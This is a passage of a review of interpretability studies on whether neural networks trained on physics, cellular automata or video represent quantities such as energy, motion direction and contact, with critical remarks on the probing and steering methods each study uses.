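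This result comes closer than any other in this area to reading out a contact test, but it has several limitations. The graph network applied its message function to pairs of particles, so it didn't have to learn to compare them. The search also received the distance r as a variable and could use an IF operation. The formula describes the output of the message function, not how the network computes it. The learned function probably rises steeply near r = 2 instead of jumping, and a search that favors simple formulas could replace that slope with a sharp threshold.

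A formula extracted from a network can also stop matching the network outside the training data. Cranmer and colleagues trained a graph network to predict the density around simulated clumps of dark matter, leaving out the densest fifth of the data. On those cases, the network's average error rose from 0.063 to 0.142, while the error of the formula extracted from it rose only from 0.081 to 0.089. The formula was more accurate there, so the network was not following it.

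The approach doesn't carry over directly to the disc simulators. The nearest equivalent of a message is the vector that one disc contributes to another through an attention head. That vector has many more than two components, and the softmax makes its weight depend on all the other discs, so the argument about sums no longer applies. Vafa and colleagues instead ran symbolic regression on a transformer's force predictions and got nonsensical formulas.

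### Energy in a language model

A language model can continue a series of numbers in its prompt without further training. In *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*, Song, Bae and colleagues (2025) asked whether such a model represents physical quantities while it does so. In a 2026 revision, they used Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model. The prompts listed the positions of three masses connected in a line by springs, over 32 to 512 time steps. The model then predicted the third mass's position for another 32 steps, while receiving the true positions of the other two. Its predictions improved as the history got longer.

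The team recorded 5,120 activations at each of 11 depths in the model just before each prediction, then correlated them with physical quantities. The strongest correlations with kinetic and potential energy occurred in the middle layers. They grew with the length of the history and were higher in successful forecasts than in failed ones. But the failed forecasts had mostly collapsed to a nearly constant position, so this comparison may reveal little about other kinds of error. Two other families of language models, Gemma 3 and Ministral 3, showed different patterns across their layers.

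The model can't have computed the actual energy, because the prompt gave only positions. If all the masses and spring constants were ten times larger, the masses would move the same way, but the energy would be ten times higher. The activations must therefore follow something that tends to vary with energy, such as the size or speed of the oscillations.

Total energy also presents a statistical problem, because it is constant throughout each trajectory and so took only 20 different values in the 20 successful trajectories the team analysed. By a rough calculation, if the activations were also constant within each trajectory, the best 30 of the 5,120 would reach correlations of about 0.6 by chance. As a control, the team used random numbers on the same scale as the energy and found no substantial correlations. This comparison is fair only if each trajectory had one random number, rather than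 a new one at each time step, and the team don't specify which they used. The problem is smaller for kinetic and potential energy, which change over time.

To find out whether the model uses these activations, Song and colleagues calculated how a tiny change in each would affect the probability of the predicted digits. In the middle layers, activations more strongly correlated with energy tended to have larger effects, but only in successful forecasts. Activations correlated with the position of the third mass showed no such tendency. This suggests that the energy-related activations are more than copies of the input, but the team only calculated these effects. They did not set the activations to represent a different energy and check whether the forecast changed to match. They explain that it is unclear how to construct such a change for a physical quantity, which is neither a yes-or-no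 property nor a category.

### Steering a fluid simulator

In *Physics Steering*, Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025) made changes of this kind in Walrus, a large transformer trained on simulations from many fields, including fluid dynamics and astrophysics. Walrus predicts how values such as pressure and velocity change on a grid, so it has no particles or colliding objects.

The team averaged the activations of a late layer over simulations of fluid flow with vortices, then subtracted the same average for smooth flow. They added this difference to the activations or subtracted it from them, at various strengths, while Walrus simulated another flow. Subtracting it made existing vortices disappear, but this result alone is ambiguous. Walrus predicts changes from one moment to the next, so an intervention that suppressed all change would also leave a flow in its smooth starting state. Adding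 the difference during a smooth flow is a better test, and it produced vortices that became better formed as the strength increased.

They used the same method for diffusion, which blurs the boundary between fluids, and for the speed of the simulation. Adding the difference between fast and slow versions of the same flow made vortices form earlier. Adding the same difference in simulations of colliding gases made shock fronts move faster, even though they had calculated it without any gas simulations. The vortex difference turned moving spots into spirals in a simulated chemical reaction, where there is no fluid to rotate.

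The team judged these effects by eye and don't report a comparison with random changes of the same size. This comparison would be especially useful for the chemical reaction, which naturally forms spirals under other conditions, so an unrelated disturbance might also have produced them. The original vortex difference also has a separate value for every place and time on the grid, so adding it could partly copy in the average vortex pattern. When the team averaged over places and times to remove this pattern, they still got a vortex in one test, but it was smaller and less well formed despite a stronger intervention.

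Some results were physically odd. Subtracting the vortex difference from a smooth flow should have flattened the pressure, but it reversed the high and low areas. Fear and colleagues leave open whether Walrus simulates a valid disturbance, follows altered but consistent physics, or only makes the output look more like a vortex. In any case, a vortex is a pattern that the laws of fluid motion produce, so adding or removing one doesn't show that the network contains those laws.

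### Neighbours in the Game of Life

The rule in Conway's Game of Life depends on neighbours, like a contact rule, though the game isn't physics. Each cell in a grid is either alive or dead. A live cell survives a step if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are.

The blog post *Transformer neural net learns to run Conway's Game of Life* describes a transformer that learned the game from random grids of up to 16 × 16 cells. According to montebicyclelo, who submitted the post to Hacker News and defended the work there, the transformer learned to make each cell attend to the 3 × 3 block around it. The learned attention weights closely resembled a hand-written matrix that selects exactly these cells. After the attention step, probes could recover each cell's previous state and number of live neighbours from its vector. These two values are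 all the information the rule requires.

One forum user objected that the attention weights are only part of the network and that nobody had shown what all the trained parameters compute together. Another asked for a check of every possible case. In response, montebicyclelo ran the network on 10,000 grids for 100 steps each and found no errors. Many of those steps were probably repetitive, since small grids tend to settle into still or repeating patterns.

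A version of the network with the hand-written attention can be checked completely, because each prediction depends on only nine cells, which have 512 possible states. That version passed on all 512. When the network computes its own attention weights, distant cells can affect them, so a complete check would have to cover all 2²⁵⁶ possible grids. montebicyclelo acknowledges that the learned approximation could therefore contain errors.

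This is the closest parallel to the collision detection heads, since it also involves attention to neighbours, but the task is easier in two ways. First, a cell has the same neighbours in every grid, so the network can learn a fixed list of positions, whereas a disc's neighbours keep changing and the network has to find them from coordinates. Second, a 3 × 3 block always contains nine cells, so if a head gives each a weight of one ninth, an average of 4/9 always means four live cells. The number of neighbours touching a disc varies, so an average alone doesn't determine the total.

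*Spatial Induction Heads* (2026) studies transformers that predict cellular automata, grid systems like the Game of Life, whose rules they have not seen in training. It proposes that the first attention layer collects information about a cell's neighbours, and the second finds earlier cells with matching neighbourhoods, whose outcomes indicate what will happen next. Blocking attention to the cells this mechanism should rely on reduced accuracy in all three settings tested, while blocking attention to the same number of random cells had little effect.

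The effect in the first layer is not very surprising, because a network can't reliably predict a cell without information about its neighbours. The effect in the second layer is more informative, because the network could have worked out the rule without looking for matching cases. If the account is correct, these networks have learned a general procedure for finding and copying precedents, and can predict correctly without representing the automaton's rule as a whole.

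### How the cases compare

| Network | What researchers read out | What happened when they changed it | What the design supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator transformers (Kantamneni and colleagues) | Numbers from the matrix that gives the next state | Predictions changed roughly as expected, without damping | Little: one attention head and no layer normalisation |
| Graph networks (Cranmer and colleagues) | Force formulas, one with a distance threshold | They report no such test | A function for each pair and, in the best cases, compact messages |
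| Qwen3-14B (Song and colleagues) | Activations correlated with energy | They made no such change | Nothing specific to physics |
| Walrus (Fear and colleagues) | Differences linked to vortices, diffusion and speed | The simulation changed in the expected direction, judged by eye | A grid, but nothing specific to these features |
| Game of Life transformer (montebicyclelo) | Attention to the 3 × 3 block | A version with hand-written attention was correct for all 512 blocks | A fixed grid |
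| Cellular automaton transformers (*Spatial Induction Heads*) | A two-stage search for matching cases | Accuracy fell when they blocked the predicted attention | A fixed grid |

The complete formulas came from the graph networks, which their designers had also helped the most. Without limits on message size, the same kind of network produced messages whose main components had almost no linear relation to the forces. Finding a clear rule in a restricted network is therefore poor evidence that an unrestricted one contains the same rule in readable form.

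The oscillator study is the strongest example of researchers reading a physical calculation from a plain transformer and changing it with roughly the predicted effect. But it involves a single object and a rule with no threshold. None of the transformers in the table had to work out which of many moving objects interact, and that is the main difficulty for a disc simulator.

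## What has been found inside models trained on video?

Researchers can read motion, physical plausibility and the approach of an obstacle from the activations of video models. But nobody appears to have found a part of these models that computes whether two objects touch. The two 2026 studies that examine physics inside video models most closely don't cover contact.

A contact test is harder to build from video because the inputs it needs are not supplied directly. A disc simulator receives four numbers per disc. A typical video model receives 16 frames of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, or about 2.4 million numbers, divided into 1,568 patches that each cover 16 × 16 pixels over two frames. Before it can compare two objects, the network has to work out which patches show the same object, where that object is and how it moves. It also has to estimate depth, because one object can overlap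 another in the image while being far behind it.

The frames may also be too coarse to show contact. In a video of the disc simulation with its box filling the width of the picture, each disc would be 8 pixels across, and a resting disc would overlap its neighbour by less than a tenth of a pixel. At 24 frames per second, a collision would last less than two frames. The network would have to infer most contacts from how the discs move before and after.

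### Where motion becomes readable

Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, studied two kinds of video encoder, networks that turn a video into internal vectors. V-JEPA 2, which they studied in three sizes, was trained to predict its own representations of hidden patches of video, while VideoMAE-v2 was trained to reconstruct the pixels of hidden patches. The team kept the networks fixed and trained probes on the residual stream at every layer. Most were linear probes applied to the average of the residual stream over all patches.

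One set of probes classified videos from the IntPhys benchmark as possible or impossible. In the impossible videos, an object vanishes, changes shape or jumps to another path. In V-JEPA 2, probe accuracy rose sharply from about 50 per cent (chance) to between 85 and 95 per cent about a third of the way through the network, peaked in the middle layers and then declined. Accuracy rose similarly in the largest VideoMAE-v2 model, but not reliably in the smaller ones.

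The team call this depth the "Physics Emergence Zone", but that name may be too specific. Probes that tested whether a video's frames had been shuffled also improved at a similar depth, while probes for counting objects or classifying images did not. The network could therefore be starting to combine information over time in this zone, whether or not the task involves physics.

To study individual physical quantities, the researchers made 392 videos of a single ball rolling without friction at constant velocity, in eight directions and at seven speeds, and 280 videos of a ball accelerating from rest. Probes could read speed and the size of the acceleration from the earliest layers, but they could read direction reliably only in the zone. Speed is probably easier because each patch covers two frames, so even the first layer can measure how much the picture changes.

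Velocity and acceleration become readable at the same stage of the network, so Joseph and colleagues conclude that it doesn't derive acceleration from velocity. Their videos can't establish this, because when a ball accelerates steadily from rest, its average speed over the clip is exactly proportional to its acceleration. A probe could therefore read acceleration from a signal for speed. Varying the balls' starting speeds would make it possible to distinguish the two.

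The best layer also varies with the task and the probe. *What Makes Video World Model Latents Action-Relevant* (2026) reports that a robot's actions are most readable from blocks 14 to 18 of V-JEPA 2 Large's 24, well after the zone. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, the best linear probe for the harder IntPhys 2 benchmark used the last of V-JEPA 2's 40 layers, although the team tried only four depths. Another benchmark counts a pair of similar videos as correct only if the probe judges both correctly. On that benchmark, a linear probe on the original V-JEPA scored 47.5 per cent, while a probe with its own attention layers scored 95.0 per cent. As with flexible alignment maps, the stronger probe may be computing part of the answer itself.

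### How the network stores direction

At the end of the zone, many MLP units respond to the direction of motion θ approximately as

activation = β₀ + β₁ cos θ + β₂ sin θ

Each unit responds most strongly to one direction of motion and less as the motion turns away from it. Together, the units' preferred directions cover the full circle. In earlier layers, information about direction is tied to particular places in the image. From layer 8 of the 24-layer model, a probe can read direction from a single patch, and a probe trained on one half of the image begins to work on the other half.

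Joseph and colleagues estimated how widely the network spreads this information by training a probe, removing the component it used from the activations, and training another on what remained. They could repeat this about 40 to 50 times before direction became unreadable, and up to 80 times near the output. An angle needs only two numbers, its sine and cosine, so most of these components must be redundant. The count may be too high, because with a few hundred videos and 1,024 dimensions, each probe finds the relevant component only approximately, and part of it survives the removal.

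The components that encode direction overlap no more than random components would with those that separate possible from impossible videos. The paper concludes that the network doesn't reuse direction to judge plausibility, but a network could still use direction by comparing an object's direction with the expected one and writing the result to a different part of the residual stream. A contact test would work in much the same way, taking two positions as inputs and producing a signal that need not resemble either.

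### Interventions on attention and direction

Joseph and colleagues also blocked attention between nearby patches within the zone and rescaled the remaining weights. The table shows what probes could decode afterward, with a test on still images from ImageNet as a control. One time step is two frames.

| Attention blocked | Direction (R²) | Possible or impossible | Still images |
|---|---|---|---|
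| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Up to 3 patches away | 0.95 | 67.2% | 33.3% |
| Up to 1 time step away | 0.94 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Both of these | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |
| Up to 3 time steps away | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |

The study's best causal evidence comes from blocking attention to nearby patches. Blocking only those nearby in space or only those nearby in time barely affects direction, but blocking both almost eliminates it, which suggests that the network can obtain direction from either set. The scores for still images hardly change, so the intervention doesn't simply disable the network.

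The team infer that direction and plausibility depend on the same local attention. The last two rows give some reason to doubt this, because one intervention removes direction but leaves plausibility above chance, and the other does the reverse. Blocking three time steps also removes over two thirds of all attention links, so it no longer tests local attention alone. Blocking the same number of links between distant patches would be a fairer comparison, but the team don't report one.

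In a second intervention, the researchers edited the activations at layer 8 to represent a chosen direction. The probes that guided the edit put the result within 0.5 degrees of the target. This is weak evidence that the edit worked, since it solves for activations that give those probes the desired reading. The researchers also measured the result with a separate probe trained on other videos, and found that the average error fell from 82.9 to 11.9 degrees.

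The separate probe shows that the edit captures more than the quirks of one set of probes. But it read the layer the team had edited, before any later part of the network had processed the change. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether V-JEPA 2's predictor would predict that the ball moves in the new direction.

### Steering plausibility

In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, Alam (2026) tried to change the 12-layer base version of VideoMAE's judgement of whether a video is physically possible. Alam trained a linear probe at each layer on 216 IntPhys videos and used its weights as a "concept activation vector", a direction in the activations meant to represent physical impossibility. Alam then steered the model by adding a multiple of this vector to every patch's activations.

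Without steering, the probe assigned the 72 test videos an average probability of 0.595 of being "impossible". Adding the vector with a strength of 5 raised the average to 1.0 and flipped the classification of 25 per cent of the videos. Subtracting it lowered the average to about 0 and flipped 75 per cent. The percentages differ because the probe had already classified about three quarters of the videos as impossible, although only half were.

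The effect is large, but at the layer where Alam measured it, simple algebra guarantees it. Let f be the average of the patch vectors, w the probe's weights, b its constant, α the strength and v = w/|w| the steering vector. The probe's score after steering at its own layer is

w · (f + αv) + b = (w · f + b) + α|w|

A large enough α therefore produces either answer, even if the network never uses the information the probe reads. The same would happen with a probe for any other property.

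Alam's main control was to add the vector at one layer at a time. At layers 0 to 5 it flipped 25 per cent of the classifications, and at layers 6 to 11 it flipped none. Alam interprets this as evidence that the representation of physics is localised to layers 0 to 5. However, the probe that measured the effect reads layer 5, which changes at later layers can't affect, so layers 6 to 11 would show no flips wherever the network represented physics.

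The results for layers 0 to 4 are more informative, because the network processes the change before the probe reads it. When Alam added the steering vector at layer 0, the resulting shift at layer 5 only partly matched it (cosine similarity 0.38). Adding it at layer 4 produced a closer match (0.72). Some match is likely for any vector, because added vectors tend to persist in the residual stream. Steering with random vectors of the same length would show how much of the effect is specific to this vector, but Alam reports no such test.

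This model also shows little sign of an emergence zone. Probe accuracy was 69.8 per cent at layer 0 and peaked at 70.1 per cent in layer 5. Alam's criterion includes every layer within 5 percentage points of the best, so the final layer would belong to the zone too.

*Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure* (2026) lists Alam's study among work that goes beyond probing. Alam's study does intervene on the network, but it still measures the outcome with a probe. VideoMAE reconstructs missing pixels and doesn't judge plausibility itself. Alam leaves for future work whether steering would change the reconstructed video.

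### Contact and collisions

Neither study tests contact as a variable. Joseph and colleagues state that contact dynamics may rely on mechanisms they did not examine. They used CLEVRER, a set of videos made to study collisions between several objects, but only to probe the objects' motion. Their graphs show an R² of at most about 0.35, much weaker than for the lone ball. Even the direction of a single object was hard to decode in these scenes.

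Alam comes closer by training a separate probe for "object solidity", which reached 75.8 per cent. But Joseph and colleagues describe the three parts of the same benchmark as object permanence, constant shape and continuous motion, so Alam's label is probably wrong. Even a probe that did measure solidity would only detect that one object had passed through another, and a network might recognise that without testing for contact.

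Other 2026 studies do probe contact or collisions. *Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation* (Zhou, 2026) probed a VideoMAEv2 model using dashcam videos that end 0.5 to 1.5 seconds before a crash or near-crash. Cues such as whether something is approaching were most readable in the middle layers, while the collision label became more readable towards the final layers. But Zhou had first trained the model to predict that label, so its final layers had to make it readable. The result therefore doesn't show that a model learns about collisions from ordinary video.

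*Can Visual World Models See Force?* (Tristram, Killeen and Navab, 2026) compared probe readings from 13 models with forces measured while people and robots handled objects. It counted a force of at least 2 newtons as contact. On the larger dataset, a probe on VideoMAEv2 scored a moment of contact higher than a moment without contact 76 per cent of the time. A model that takes only single images as input reached 75 per cent, and predicting contact from the robot's task alone gave 68 per cent. The probes may therefore rely largely on how a scene looks during contact, such as a gripper closed around a handle. No model's activations explained more than 17 per cent of the variation in force during contact.

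The closest work to collision detection is on video generators that let a user move around a scene. In *Non-penetrating World Models*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) commanded six of these generators to move into solid obstacles. On average, the generated video went through the obstacle or erased it on 74 per cent of routes. Yet a small added network, with under two million parameters, could predict from the generators' activations whether a movement would hit something before the next frames were generated. When tested on true video histories, it missed at most 11.5 per cent of the unsafe commands. Using the network to replace unsafe movements reduced the violations to 16 per cent.

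In one generator, Dai and colleagues found that the added network chose much better movements when it read the generator's activations than when it read the pixels or the compressed frames that the generator works on. The generator's processing therefore makes obstacles easier for the added network to read. Activations from the tenth block onwards were about equally useful, so the information is not confined to a single layer.

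Dai and colleagues conclude that the generator has information about where the walls are but doesn't use it. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, because the generator's activations may contain only the layout of the scene. The added network scores 34 possible movements at each decision, and the generator has processed at most one of them. For the others, the added network, which they trained on true distances from a game engine, must compare the movement with the distance to the wall.

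The drop in violations doesn't show that the generator uses this information either, because the drop comes from changing the user's command. A stronger test would keep the command fixed, edit the activations to encode a closer wall, and check whether movement in the generated video stops sooner.
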